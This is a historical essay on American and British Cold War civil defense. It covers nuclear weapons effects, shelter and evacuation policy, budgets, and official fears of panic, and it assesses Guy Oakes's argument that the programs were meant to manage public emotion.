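# Civil defense and the management of nuclear fear in the United States and Britain

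## What was civil defense, and what was it meant to protect people from?

Civil defense means protecting civilians and keeping their society running when an enemy attacks. From 1950 to the mid-1980s, the American and British governments ran civil defense programs against nuclear attack. They trained volunteers, put up sirens, published shelter advice and held national exercises. The attack never came, so nobody knows how well the preparations would have worked. Many historians argue that the programs served to manage public feeling as much as to save lives. What a nuclear weapon could do to a city changed quickly during the 1950s, which matters for judging that argument.

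British law defined civil defense very widely. Jacquelyn Arnold, in a doctoral thesis on British policy, adopts the definition in the Civil Defence Act of 1948, which covers any measures "not amounting to actual combat" that defend the country against foreign attack. These include sirens, stocks of bandages and bunkers for ministers. British planners worked to keep a government in existence as well as to keep the public alive, according to the Institute of Historical Research's *Civil defence a nuclear smokescreen* (2010), a short notice of a history by Matthew Grant.

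### Blast, heat, radiation and fallout

A nuclear explosion harms people in four ways. A flash of heat travels at the speed of light, burns exposed skin and starts fires. Immediate radiation, a burst of gamma rays and neutrons, arrives with the heat and damages living tissue. The blast, a wave of compressed air, then knocks buildings down on the people inside them. Fallout arrives later and forms when a bomb explodes at or near ground level. The fireball draws up earth and rubble, mixes it with radioactive material and lifts it high into the air. The wind then carries this dust to places the explosion did not reach, where it settles.

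Estimates of the Hiroshima bomb's yield run from 12.5 to 20 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), and American civil defense planners of the 1950s used the higher figure. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the air force would have needed 210 B-29 bombers to do the same damage with ordinary bombs, according to *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe 1981), a history of American civil defense written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The survey team attributed 50 to 60 percent of the deaths to falling and flying debris and burning buildings, 20 to 30 percent to flash burns, and 15 to 20 percent to radiation sickness.

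That last figure is lower than many people would guess. Gamma rays and neutrons cannot get through more than a few kilometers of air, and according to SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, a scientific survey, anyone close enough to receive a lethal dose was more likely to die outright from blast or heat. Both Japanese bombs also burst well above the ground, which limited fallout, so early planners had little reason to dwell on it. Blanchard (1986), in *American Civil Defense 1945*, a monograph by a FEMA planner, notes that officials considered fallout a local, nonlethal hazard before the ground-level hydrogen bomb tests.

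A blast shelter costs far more than a fallout shelter because it has to resist the pressure wave, which calls for deep or heavily reinforced construction. A fallout shelter only has to put enough earth, brick or concrete between people and the dust outside, and an ordinary basement already provides some of that shielding. However, a fallout shelter will not save people who are too close to the explosion.

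### What the hydrogen bomb changed

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting atoms. A hydrogen bomb also forces light atoms together and can be far more powerful, with a yield that can reach megatons (millions of tons of TNT). The United States set off its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953.

Destruction does not grow in step with yield. A blast wave spreads through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so the distance at which the blast keeps a given strength grows only with the cube root of the yield. Compare a 10-megaton hydrogen bomb with a 20-kiloton bomb of the Hiroshima kind:

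- Yield: 10,000 kilotons ÷ 20 kilotons = 500 times as much energy.
- Radius: the cube root of 500 is about 7.9, so damage of any given severity reaches about 8 times as far.
- Area: 7.9 × 7.9 is about 63, so the same damage covers about 63 times as much ground.

Officials used the rule even though it assumes flat ground and bursts at comparable heights, and real damage would be patchier. The Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA), the main American agency of the 1950s, published a set of damage zones in its report for 1953, which Yoshpe reprints. Partial damage extends 2 miles from a 20-kiloton bomb and 7.4 miles from a one-megaton bomb. The larger bomb has 50 times the yield, and its damage reaches 3.7 times as far, which matches the cube root of 50. By the same rule, a 10-megaton bomb would cause damage out to almost 16 miles, across a circle of nearly 800 square miles, more than twice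 the land area of New York City. Its zone of virtually complete destruction would have a radius of about four miles, compared with half a mile for the 20-kiloton bomb.

In September 1950, American planners were drawing rings of "mutual aid" around each likely target, assuming that neighboring towns would send fire engines and doctors into the damaged center. A 10-megaton bomb undermined this plan because it would also hit many of those towns. By 1956, a House committee wanted to retire "the tin hat and the sand bucket" of the wartime air raid warden. Limn's *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival* quotes this phrase in its account of how planners turned from saving individual cities to preserving the economy as a whole.

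Fallout widened the problem again. After the Bravo test in the Pacific in March 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission reported that 7,000 square miles downwind were contaminated. That is about nine times the 800 square miles of blast damage from a 10-megaton bomb, though Bravo was somewhat larger. Lethal dust could now reach farming counties that contained no likely targets. The British Online Archives' *A threat of the utmost gravity to our survival as a nation* explains that the implication was worse for a country the size of Britain, because the danger was no longer confined to individual cities. William Strath, the civil servant whom ministers asked to study the matter in 1955, thought Britain unlikely to survive as a functioning society, according to the London Review of Books' *No Place for Grumblers*.

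### Shelter, evacuation, then shelter again

American policy went through three phases in about a decade, none of them based on new ideas. The Strategic Bombing Survey had already recommended both shelters and evacuation in 1946, and called them complementary.

At first, people were to take cover where they were, and the FCDA hoped to provide better shelters. Its first budget request, in March 1951, included $250 million to start a program that would first find existing buildings that could serve as shelters, then strengthen others, and finally build new ones in the most likely target cities that still had too few. Congress refused the money then and for the rest of Harry Truman's presidency.

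Val Peterson, a former governor of Nebraska who took over the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) in March 1953, stopped asking Congress to fund public shelters. That June he told the House Appropriations Committee that bigger weapons could turn public shelters in large cities into "death traps". If nobody near the center could survive, the only option left was evacuation. By 1955 he was telling city dwellers to "Stay and die, or move out and survive", in the wording given by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014).

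Cities might not have enough time to evacuate. In 1954 Peterson estimated that a city could expect an hour or an hour and a half of warning, and less in some places. He was counting on a chain of radar stations, then under construction, to extend that to between four and six hours, so cities began planning for a warning they did not yet have. Then the Bravo test showed that an evacuation could take families clear of the blast and still leave them sitting in their cars under the fallout. Peterson responded by combining evacuation with shelter, so that people would leave the target area and then take cover from fallout where they arrived. Blanchard records that one plan of the period had evacuees digging trenches along the highways and covering them with tarpaper.

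Ballistic missiles discredited evacuation for a time, because they would leave only a few minutes' warning, while bombers took hours to cross an ocean. In the spring of 1956 Peterson conceded to a House subcommittee that shelter would be the only choice once the missiles arrived, and that the plans Congress had rejected under his predecessor were "sensible". The Soviet Union fired its first successful intercontinental missile in August 1957. Evacuation planning continued anyway, and in its report for fiscal 1958 the FCDA counted 45 states working on survival plans that relied heavily on moving people by road.

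Fallout shelters replaced evacuation. They were more modest than the shelters of 1951, largely because of cost. In December 1956 the FCDA proposed a $32 billion national system. About $22 or $23 billion of that would protect 100 million people against blast and fire, at roughly $225 a person, and $6.8 billion would protect 68 million rural people against fallout alone, at roughly $100 a person. President Dwight Eisenhower referred the proposal to a panel of advisers, the Gaither Committee, which in November 1957 recommended the fallout shelters but only further research on blast protection. Eisenhower declined to fund even the fallout shelters. His administration's 1958 shelter policy offered information, surveys and a few prototypes, and left most of the building to others.

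In 1961, John F. Kennedy secured federal money to locate, mark and stock fallout shelter space in existing buildings. That May, he told Congress that civil defense could give no assurance of blast protection, and he justified it as "insurance" in case deterrence, the threat to retaliate, failed to prevent a war. A fallout shelter policy means accepting that a great many people close to the targets will die and trying to save those beyond the reach of the blast and fire.

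Evacuation returned in 1975 as "crisis relocation." Planners intended to empty likely target areas over a period of days as a crisis worsened, because missiles would arrive too quickly for people to evacuate after a launch. The plan required leaders to recognize early enough that a crisis would end in war. Blanchard, who worked in the program and wanted a stronger one, doubted they could.

Bigger bombs and shorter warning times explain most of these shifts in policy, but not how they began. Congress rejected the first shelter plan in 1951, more than a year before anyone had exploded a thermonuclear device. Blanchard thinks the main obstacles were always political and social rather than technical, and the dates support his view, at least for the early years.

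### The agencies and their money

The American program changed hands often. The National Security Resources Board did the early planning, and Truman created the FCDA by executive order on December 1, 1950. In 1958 the FCDA merged with a mobilization agency to form what became the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization. In 1961 Kennedy moved the main civil defense work to a new Office of Civil Defense in the Pentagon, and in 1964 the Pentagon transferred that office to the Army. The Defense Civil Preparedness Agency took over in 1972, and FEMA absorbed it in 1979.

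In the 1950s and for most of the 1960s, Congress usually gave these agencies much less than they asked for. By the 1970s the requests had shrunk, and Congress granted nearly all of what they sought. For fiscal 1977 it voted $87 million, more than the $76 million requested. When the requests grew again in the 1980s, Congress went back to cutting them heavily. The figures below are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and come from Yoshpe for the years up to 1964 and from Blanchard for the 1980s.

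| Fiscal year | Requested | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 403.0 | 31.8 | 8% |
| 1952 | 535.0 | 75.3 | 14% |
| 1953 | 600.0 | 43.0 | 7% |
| 1962 (Kennedy's shelter request) | 207.6 | 207.6 | 100% |
| 1963 (before a supplement) | 695.0 | 113.0 | 16% |
| 1964 | 346.9 | 111.6 | 32% |
| 1983 | 252.0 | 147.8 | 59% |
| 1984 | 253.0 | 169.0 | 67% |

Congress approved only one of the requests in the table in full, the one Kennedy made in 1961 during the Berlin crisis. The FCDA was partly to blame for the early failures. Its first head, Millard Caldwell, gave an off-the-cuff estimate of $300 billion for a comprehensive system, which he was not proposing, and opponents quoted the figure for years. His officials could not tell the committees how many lives the $250 million for shelters would save. Many members of Congress also thought that civil defense was the responsibility of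 the states, the towns and the citizens themselves. Of the $75 million that Congress voted for 1952, $56 million went to medicines and other emergency supplies.

Yoshpe and Blanchard, who both wrote for the agency that ran civil defense, regard these sums as a national failing. A reader who doubts that shelters would have worked could conclude from the same table that Congress was being sensible. Either way, the public had less protection than officials described.

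Britain reorganized its civil defense less often than the United States did. The UK Parliament's *Civil Defence Act 1948* made ministers responsible for organizing, equipping and training civil defense forces. The Home Office did much of the central planning, local councils carried out many of the duties, and from 1949 a volunteer Civil Defence Corps trained to rescue survivors. According to an article on PoliticsHome, early planners expected that a conventional war might last for months before an atomic bomb fell, leaving time for an orderly evacuation of the cities. The Corps peaked at 330,000 volunteers in 1954, according to the same article.

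The hydrogen bomb and a weak economy made that plan hard to sustain. The British government mostly responded by cutting civil defense, whereas American officials replaced one policy with another. Britain's 1957 defense white paper reduced civil defense while stressing how destructive the new weapons were. Grant argues in *Home Defence and the Sandys Defence White Paper, 1957* that ministers never worked out how civil defense should fit with a strategy of deterrence. After another round of cuts, the government stood down the Corps in 1968. The 1948 Act was still the legal basis for British civil defense when public debate about it resumed in the early 1980s.

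### Timeline, 1949 to 1986

- 1949: Britain sets up the Civil Defence Corps. The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb in August.
- 1950: Truman creates the FCDA in December, and signs the Federal Civil Defense Act the following month.
- 1952: Britain tests an atomic bomb. The United States explodes a thermonuclear device.
- 1953: The Soviet Union follows with its own. The FCDA begins to favor evacuation.
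- 1954: The Bravo test reveals the reach of fallout in March. The FCDA holds the first Operation Alert, a yearly national exercise, in June.
- 1957: Britain tests a hydrogen bomb and cuts civil defense. The Soviet Union fires an intercontinental missile.
- 1958: British campaigners found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, by the date in *National Service & Civil Defence*. The FCDA merges into a larger agency.
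- 1961: Operation Alert takes place for the last time. Congress funds Kennedy's fallout shelter program.
- 1964: A Senate subcommittee shelves the bill to subsidize new shelters.
- 1968: Britain disbands the Civil Defence Corps.
- 1972: The Defense Civil Preparedness Agency replaces the Office of Civil Defense.
- 1975: The US Defense Secretary orders work on crisis relocation plans.
- 1979: FEMA takes over American civil defense.
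- 1982: The Reagan administration asks Congress to start a seven-year, $4.2 billion program.
- 1986: The UK Parliament's *Civil Protection in Peacetime Act 1986* (1986) lets councils use civil defense resources for peacetime disasters.

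## Why did officials expect panic, and were they right?

American officials believed that a frightened public could lose a war. They feared that survivors of an atomic attack might flee and block the roads, riot, stop turning up for work, or demand that the government make peace. This worry predated the Federal Civil Defense Administration. Ghamari-Tabrizi's *Death and Resurrection in the Early Cold War* describes how Army staff combed through studies of bombed cities in 1945 and 1946 to learn what made civilians hold out or give up. In 1947 David Dill, scientific director of the Army Chemical Corps, said that a gas attack would demoralize more people through fright than it would kill or permanently injure. No enemy had ever bombed a large American city, so nobody knew from experience how its people would behave.

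Deterrence gave officials another reason to care about public fear, even if no bomb ever fell. Oakes (1993) argues in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* that the threat to retaliate depended on a public willing to risk nuclear war, and that Americans would accept the risk only if they thought they could survive. In a book the following year, he called the official response emotion management, meaning the deliberate shaping of public feeling.

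Officials used "panic" loosely to describe what they feared. Strictly, it means fear so strong that people stop thinking and do things that harm themselves or others. Flight is different, because leaving a burning district is often sensible. People may also disbelieve a warning, or believe it and still do nothing. A government that expects panic will try to calm people, which is the wrong response if they are not alarmed enough to act.

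### Project East River

In 1951 the FCDA, the National Security Resources Board and the Defense Department commissioned Project East River, a large study of civil defense. They gave the work to Associated Universities, a research organization sponsored by several leading universities. The Army Signal Corps opened contract talks in June, and the full staff, drawn from universities, government and industry, first met in New York that November. The report ran to about 1,000 pages. Associated Universities released about a third of it in January 1953, according to Physics Today's *Project East River* (1953). One part, Associated Universities' *Civil Defense Aspects of Biological, Chemical, and Radiological Warfare* (1952), covers attacks on crops and animals as well as on people.

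The staff treated a nuclear attack as a management problem. They proposed to divide it into parts, and to go on dividing until each part was small enough for somebody to deal with at reasonable cost. As Oakes describes the method, planners began by splitting the crisis into three phases, each with one objective:

- Before the attack, the objective was preparedness. The government would teach the public what to do and train volunteers for specialized services, such as firefighting, rescue, first aid, feeding refugees and clearing roads.
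- During the attack, it was survival. People would protect themselves, volunteers would go to work, and essential officials would move to safer sites.
- After the attack, it was recovery. Planners at the National Security Resources Board imagined crews of skilled workers traveling from city to city to repair transport links, factories and houses.

Civil defense planners treated panic as one more job for a trained service. Plans from 1950 called for 15 million volunteers, and those in the police service would arrest or even shoot survivors who panicked, looted or rioted. The East River staff thought most Americans underestimated the danger, but they also worried that anyone who grasped the scale of an all-out attack might conclude that nothing could be done.

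Breaking the attack into tasks was also a response to that feeling. Joseph Bobbitt, a psychologist at the National Institute of Mental Health, had told a Chemical Corps conference in 1950 that doing work they were trained for reliably reduced people's anxiety, and that realistic information from a trusted authority reassured them. On that view, citizens who had a job to do, such as carrying stretchers, would be less likely to despair or run.

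The method works best when the parts are independent, but a bomb that destroys the fire station may also block the roads and kill the firefighters. Specialists advising the President made much the same point four years later, warning that physical damage, social breakdown and despair would each make the others worse.

### Panic as a weapon

In August 1953, Val Peterson, the head of the FCDA, put the fear of panic before a mass audience in a *Collier's* article titled "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?" Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Pass the Panic-Proof Test?* reprints long passages from it. Peterson compared panic to the atomic bomb because it too could set off a chain reaction, and suggested that it might be the cheapest way to win a war. He wrote that 90 percent of all emergency measures would depend on preventing panic in the first 90 seconds after the explosion. The basis for this figure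 is unclear.

Peterson's main example was Manhattan. He wrote that if everyone left the financial district's offices at once, people might fill the narrow streets several feet deep. A rumor of safety at the island's southern tip could draw a crowd large enough to push thousands into the harbor, and those who got off the island would become a hungry, pillaging mob. He added that 1,600 people had died at a riverside park in Hiroshima when new arrivals forced them into the water. Even if that is right, a deadly crush among people seeking refuge does not show that they had lost their reason. Most of his other cases were armies that broke and ran, from the Persians at Marathon to inexperienced troops in the American Civil War.

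In the article, he also told readers that Americans were "the most panic-prone" of peoples (quoted in Singleton, 2017, *The Feeling American*). A self-test let readers find out how panic-proof they were. In one part, they had to count crosses on the page while an alarm clock rang beside them. The more practical advice that accompanied the test was to buy a battery-powered radio, store three days' food and water, build a home shelter, and learn about the enemy's weapons.

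Peterson feared that people would leave without a plan or in the wrong direction. He did not oppose flight itself, since he was turning the FCDA toward evacuation that same year.

### What the 1956 panel told the President

In 1956 Peterson recruited a panel to advise President Eisenhower and the National Security Council on how people would react to nuclear war. Its members included psychiatrists, social scientists, a newspaper editor and a retired Air Force general. The chairman, the physician Frank Fremont-Smith, had told the Chemical Corps conference in 1950 that the country was "relatively ripe for a panic reaction", but his panel reached a different judgment.

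*A Report to the President and the National Security Council* (1956), a top-secret study by the Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development, assumes a Soviet attack in 1959 that would destroy about 90 metropolitan areas and cause 50 million casualties, at least 30 million of them fatal. The panel told Eisenhower that, unless the government drastically improved the public's preparation, such an attack would jeopardize support for the government and the war effort and "might well result in national disintegration".

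The panel thought the widespread problems would be hoarding, petty crime, absenteeism, poor work, selfishness and hostility toward the authorities. It expected panic, riots, pillage, rape and sabotage to be much less common, though they might increase if disorder persisted. The members knew that experts tend to expect the worst of the public, and they cited the British, who had made that mistake before the bombing of the Second World War.

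The panel expected the hostility to come from surprise, as it had in Germany, where Hermann Goering assured people that enemy bombers would not reach their cities and became a target of public anger when they did. The panel thought many Americans were open to a similar shock because they believed that air defenses would stop nearly all the bombers. Another large group accepted that an attack could succeed but thought nothing useful could be done about it. The panel blamed these beliefs on the government's failure to get information across rather than on secrecy, since it found that enough information was available. Surveys showed that 62 percent of Americans knew what civil defense was, but probably no more than 3 percent were significantly involved in it.

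The panel proposed a national program of repeated small-group discussions, run through unions, clubs, veterans' posts and farmers' organizations, with the President and the Cabinet present at the launch. The discussions would cover national security as a whole, including how to prevent a war. The panel warned against dwelling on gory details, which could make people apathetic, and against leaving out the grim facts. It thought that after perhaps three years of discussions, an attack on the same scale would do much the same physical damage, but the public would go on supporting the government and the war effort. The panel conceded that nobody could prove any of this.

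Another passage is relevant to the fear that the public would demand peace. The panel expected that if Americans learned only how destructive the weapons were, most would want to avoid nuclear war whatever the consequences and would stop supporting policies that risked one. Officials could count this as a failure of morale, but it differs from panic because a calm person could also decide that the policy was not worth the danger.

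### What people did when the sirens sounded

On the night of September 22, 1959, the Chicago White Sox won their league championship. The city's fire commissioner, who was also acting head of its civil defense corps, celebrated by sounding the air raid sirens for five minutes. They went off at 10:30, forty minutes after the game ended, and hardly anyone had been warned. Some telephone operators at first told callers to take cover.

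Four graduate students at the University of Chicago saw a chance to study a false alarm in a large city. They had in mind the listeners whom Orson Welles frightened with his radio play about a Martian invasion. The National Opinion Research Center's *Joy in Mudville* (1960) reports what they found. Interviewers questioned 241 heads of household across the city, and the numbers shrink quickly:

- 197 had heard the siren.
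- 102 considered, if only for a moment, that it might mean a real air raid.
- About 50 thought of doing something to protect themselves, usually going to the basement.
- 6 did something.

The siren did frighten people. About a third of those who heard it thought first of an air raid, and another third thought first of the ball game. Among those who considered a raid at any point, about half were at least fairly certain of it for a time. In the same group, 76 percent of the women and 42 percent of the men admitted feeling scared. Most gave up the idea within a minute or so, but more than a third held it for five to ten minutes.

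Of the six families that acted, one woke and dressed the children and began collecting blankets, water and canned food to take under the stairs. Two people went to their basements, one got the children out of bed, and one hid under a table. Only the sixth came close to panic, running around the house wanting to do something without knowing what.

Nearly everyone else who took the siren seriously tried to check it. They turned on the radio, paid closer attention to the television, looked out of the window, or asked whoever was in the room. When the interviewers asked why they had not taken cover, many said they had not been sure enough, or that nothing else suggested an attack, since the lights were on and the broadcasts were continuing. Others said there was nothing worth doing, or that they did not know what to do. People who had been frightened gave this last kind of answer more often than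 those who had not.

The signal the commissioner chose meant that an attack was possible but at least 31 minutes away, and the official instruction was to tune the radio to one of two emergency frequencies, not to take shelter. People who turned on the radio were therefore doing roughly what the government wanted. But almost nobody tuned to the emergency frequencies, and only about a quarter of household heads knew where to find them.

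Checking can also do harm even when no one panics. The instructions were to stay off the telephone. Only 11 of the 241 households made a call, but the researchers estimated that this meant about 50,000 calls across the city, enough to jam many exchanges. Some callers could not get a dial tone, which frightened them more.

Among people who thought of a raid, those who had already considered how to protect themselves were more likely to have been frightened, and so were those who knew the emergency frequencies. This result would have been awkward for officials who wanted the public to be both prepared and calm. The researchers warned that another factor might explain the pattern. If the pattern held up, they wrote, an active civil defense program would have to accept a more apprehensive public.

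An earlier false alarm produced even less excitement. An electrical fault set off the sirens in Oakland, California, on a weekday morning in May 1955, and William Scott of the University of Michigan studied the reaction for the FCDA. A very large share of those who heard the sirens thought they were a practice alert. The Chicago researchers suggested that people were more ready to believe in an attack at night, and that Oakland's frequent practice alerts may have contributed. If the practice alerts did contribute, drills meant to prepare people also gave them a reason to ignore a real warning.

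People have to work out what a siren means, but Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 was explicit. A phone message told people that a ballistic missile was on its way and that they should take shelter, and officials took 38 minutes to correct it. The response to the sirens in Chicago is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to such an explicit message.

### When people did run

A rumor caused the clearest case of flight. In August 1955 floods covered much of Port Jervis, New York. Soon after the water left the streets, a false report spread in the middle of the night that a large dam above the city had burst. About a quarter of the inhabitants fled within an hour. The FCDA and other sponsors funded *The Effects of a Threatening Rumor on a Disaster-Stricken Community* (Danzig, Thayer and Galanter, 1958), a study of why some people fled and others stayed.

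The people of Port Jervis had good reason to believe the report, although their flight resembled the stampede Peterson had warned about. They had just lived through a flood, and talk of the dam giving way had gone around for days. Unlike many frightened Chicagoans, they also knew what to do. The report was wrong, but leaving is the right response to a burst dam. Even so, about three quarters of the city did not leave within that hour.

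### Do false alarms tell us anything about a real attack?

Nobody died in Chicago, the sirens stopped after five minutes, and many people could readily attribute them to the ball game. The interviews took place five to thirteen weeks later, and people who had behaved badly may have preferred not to mention it. A defender of Peterson could fairly say that none of this tests his prediction, which was about survivors in a bombed city.

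Disaster researchers of the period worked on the assumption that peacetime disasters could show how people would behave in a nuclear war. Ghamari-Tabrizi calls this the "Grand Analogy" and finds that all the researchers doubted it at one time or another. Shirley Star, who led the Chicago center's disaster research, said in 1950 that no peacetime disaster would match the one war would bring, so she wanted to study many and look for what they had in common. Later in the decade, government advisers listed some features of nuclear war that peacetime disasters lacked: two weeks of confinement, a danger nobody could see, and damage to the whole of society instead of one town.

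Bombed cities offer better evidence than false alarms, and American officials had it years before Peterson's article. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that German civilians lost confidence in their leaders under repeated air raids but kept working efficiently for as long as they had the means. At Hiroshima, crowds fled the fires, but the next day people came back by the thousands to look for relatives and help. Within two days the surviving districts had electricity and the railroad was running again. This behavior counts heavily against the idea that survivors turn into a mob.

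The record does not show what would happen if 90 cities burned at once and no undamaged region was left to send help. The panel's forecast of a slow collapse, in which people stop working and turn on the government, could still be right, and no false alarm or flood could test it. But little in the record suggests that panic would be the main danger even then. Albert Biderman, a sociologist who studied prisoners of war and concentration camps as a guide to life in a fallout shelter, told a government symposium in 1960 that prisoners of war had typically become withdrawn rather than hysterical. He thought shelter planners should worry about depression.

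## Was the purpose to protect people or to manage their feelings?

The fear of panic explains why officials wanted a calm public, but not why the same officials worked to alarm people about a Soviet attack. Guy Oakes, a philosopher at Monmouth University, offers an explanation for both, arguing that American civil defense existed mainly to make nuclear deterrence acceptable at home. The bookseller Schweitzer Online's description of his 1994 book, *The Imaginary War*, puts the thesis most bluntly: nobody could have protected Americans from a real attack, national security officials knew it, and the "real purpose" of the programs was to instill moral resolve. A historian could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

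### Why deterrence seemed to need civil defense

Oakes starts from strategy. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The United States would prevent a Soviet attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
2. Soviet leaders would take the threat seriously only if they thought Americans would carry it out, at the risk of losing their own cities.
3. Soviet leaders would doubt this if the American public was plainly unwilling to run the risk.
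4. The public would run it only if people expected to survive a nuclear war and, after some rebuilding, to go back to the lives they had before.
5. Civil defense supplied that expectation by teaching people that they could protect themselves.

Strategists wrote a great deal about how to convince Moscow. Oakes thinks historians had neglected the other half of the problem, convincing Americans. In *Mobilizing for World War III*, a 2013 review of an article on civil defense films, he points out that, oddly, the threat could prevent a war only if the country seemed ready for it to fail.

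If Oakes is right, a civil defense program could succeed by persuading people they would survive, even if the shelters would not have saved them. This makes the thesis hard to test, because sincere and cynical officials might have issued the same pamphlets.

The weakest part of Oakes's argument is the claim that people accept the risk of war only if they expect to survive it. Many people support a threat because they think it will work, and never ask what happens if it doesn't. Eisenhower's 1956 panel found that many Americans were already fatalistic about an attack, yet deterrence remained national policy. Britain is a harder case for Oakes, because its government cut civil defense in 1957 and kept relying on deterrence. It would probably not have done so if it thought deterrence depended on the public's hope of survival.

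A claim about motive, though, requires only that American officials believed the link existed, and some of them probably did. The same panel warned that bare facts about the weapons would reduce support for the government, which is very close to Oakes's reasoning. But the warning came from outside advisers more than five years after the FCDA began work, so it cannot show why the program started.

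### Fear without terror

Singleton quotes Oakes's full definition of emotion management, which covers more than calming people down. Such a system teaches people which feelings are possible and what their feelings mean, sets norms for what they ought to feel and how they should show it, and gives them techniques for following those norms.

Officials wanted people to feel a moderate, useful fear. In *Exposed to Nuclear Energy*, an article on children's books of the 1950s, Strejan-Hamblen summarizes Oakes's distinction between "nuclear fear" and "nuclear terror". Fear would make people volunteer, learn first aid and support the struggle against communism, while terror would leave them helpless, and then either indifferent or hysterical. Officials therefore had to give out enough bad news to cause fear but not terror.

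Fear could also lead people to conclusions the government did not want. In January 1946 Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, told readers of *Collier's* in an article called "I Am a Frightened Man" that he was writing to frighten them too. He hoped that frightened people would demand international control of nuclear technology. Singleton argues that civil defense helped stifle this kind of politics. If officials taught that strong fear was a sign of personal instability, they could treat a protester's fear as a symptom and ignore the protester's argument.

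The campaigns may well have managed people's feelings, but it is harder to show that officials intended this, partly because they disagreed among themselves about panic. In 1955, two years after Val Peterson called Americans the most panic-prone of peoples, his own agency issued a bulletin meant to debunk the idea.

Scholars can also easily see emotion management where the evidence for it is weak. Strejan-Hamblen reads Dr. Seuss's *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back* (1958) as part of the fear campaign, with the spreading pink stain as communism and the "Voom" that cleans it up as the atomic bomb. But Strejan-Hamblen concedes that it is unclear whether the publisher ever sent the book to the FCDA. The book could share a theme with the government's campaign without being connected to it.

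### The conventionalization argument

To make survival believable, officials needed to depict nuclear war as something people could imagine getting through. Oakes calls their reasoning the conventionalization argument. In this argument, people can handle two threats with basically the same methods if the threats have basically the same effects. A nuclear attack would resemble the bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War, so the methods that had served Londoners in the Blitz of 1940 and 1941 would serve Americans too.

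Americans had to take the comparison on trust because nobody had bombed their cities, while the British could draw on their own memories. In *Book Review*, Curtis (2017), reviewing a collection that Matthew Grant co-edited, reports Grant's argument that the experience of the Blitz, together with a robust civil defense program, at first eased the British public's fears. After the hydrogen bomb, people also drew their ideas of nuclear war from other sources, including science fiction and pictures of the tests.

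Arnold Ringstad, in the 2012 article that Oakes reviewed, thinks American films changed in a similar way. He compared films from the early 1950s, such as *You Can Beat the Atomic Bomb*, with films from around 1960, such as *Walt Builds a Family Fallout Shelter*. According to Oakes, Ringstad found that the later films dropped the comparison with conventional bombing and most of the anti-communism, used a narrator instead of characters and a plot, and gave realistic, practical information where the earlier ones had been frivolous or wrong.

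Oakes replied by citing "Retrospect," a television series that Ringstad had left out. CBS broadcast the fifteen-minute programs for the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization, the FCDA's successor. Douglas Edwards, who read the network's evening news, presented the series, and the set was a concrete-block fallout shelter with bunk beds and canned food. In one program Edwards chatted with a couple from Topeka, Kansas, who had spent a week in their shelter with eight children. In another, a farmer showed off an underground barn with room for four cattle and two horses. The series treated fallout as a kind of household dust that people could deal with using ordinary cleaning and a Geiger counter. It also assumed a single bomb on a single city, while the government's own planners expected hundreds of bombs on scores of cities.

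Considering only a single bomb is a serious omission, and it weakens Ringstad's claim that the later material was realistic. A family that left its shelter after two weeks would find shops, police and running water only if the rest of the country was largely undamaged.

Ringstad has the better case on the conventionalization argument itself. As Oakes defines it, the argument begins with the claim that nuclear bombs have much the same effects as ordinary bombs. The later films dropped that claim, because they were mostly about fallout, which ordinary bombs do not produce, but they kept the conclusion that a family with simple skills could cope. Oakes answers that this conclusion was always the core of the argument, and calls Ringstad's revised version "a distinction without a difference". But if conventionalization covers any message that ordinary people can do something useful, then it also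 covers sound advice. Sheltering behind thick walls, for example, does reduce the radiation dose from fallout, even though nuclear bombs differ from ordinary ones.

### What Eisenhower said in private

Oakes bases his case that officials knew better mainly on two records from Eisenhower's presidency. The earlier is the minutes of a Cabinet meeting on June 17, 1955, the last day of that year's Operation Alert, an exercise that assumed an attack had killed 8.2 million people and left 24 million homeless.

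When the Cabinet discussed whether the government could compensate people for property lost in a nuclear war, Eisenhower thought the question rather beside the point. Millions would need soup kitchens, he said, and anyone who had lost only property would be lucky. He said the country would have to be run like one large, closely regimented camp. The ordinary processes of government would not work, and the great problem would be "how to mobilize what is left of 165 million people and win a war". He doubted the exercise's assumption that the Soviet Union would stop at one strike. He added that there were so many possibilities that, logically, one should have an infinite number of plans.

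At the end he wondered aloud how such an exercise might affect the Soviet general staff. He thought watching the Americans would probably not impress them, but if they ran their own test, they might see that war would be "only an unmitigated catastrophe".

Oakes concludes that Eisenhower had stopped believing a nuclear attack could be planned for, and that the FCDA's public message was from then on a deception. The minutes clearly support part of this. The campaigns implied that life after an attack would be much like life before it, and Eisenhower did not believe that. But he also talked about feeding survivors and organizing them to fight, so he expected some people to survive. He could fairly call a war that kills a third of the population a "catastrophe" and still think that preparation might have kept the toll from reaching half. The remark about infinite plans is weaker evidence than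 Oakes makes it, since preparation can be worthwhile without a plan for every case, just as a fire department is worth having without a separate plan for every building.

The second record is Eisenhower's diary entry for January 23, 1956. He had received a report describing two versions of a war that would begin that July. In the first, the country had no warning until radar picked up the bombers. The economy collapsed almost completely, the federal government was wiped out and the states improvised new arrangements. About 65 percent of the population needed medical care, and most of the injured could not get it. In the second, the country knew a month ahead that an attack was coming, but not on which day, and its losses were not significantly different. The United States could have reduced them only by striking first during that month, which Eisenhower ruled out as contrary to American tradition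 and impossible to get through Congress. He wrote that survivors would be "digging ourselves out of ashes".

This is the more damaging of the two for civil defense, because a month is plenty of time to evacuate a city. If the analysts assumed that people would use the month to leave and it still made no difference, then evacuation was close to worthless. The passages Oakes quotes do not show whether they assumed that.

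Oakes also relies on Eisenhower's observation that the damage was limited less by "our own defense arrangements" than by the size of the Soviet stockpile. Oakes takes the phrase to mean civil defense, but it could equally mean radar, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, which most people in Washington had in mind when they talked about defending the country against bombers.

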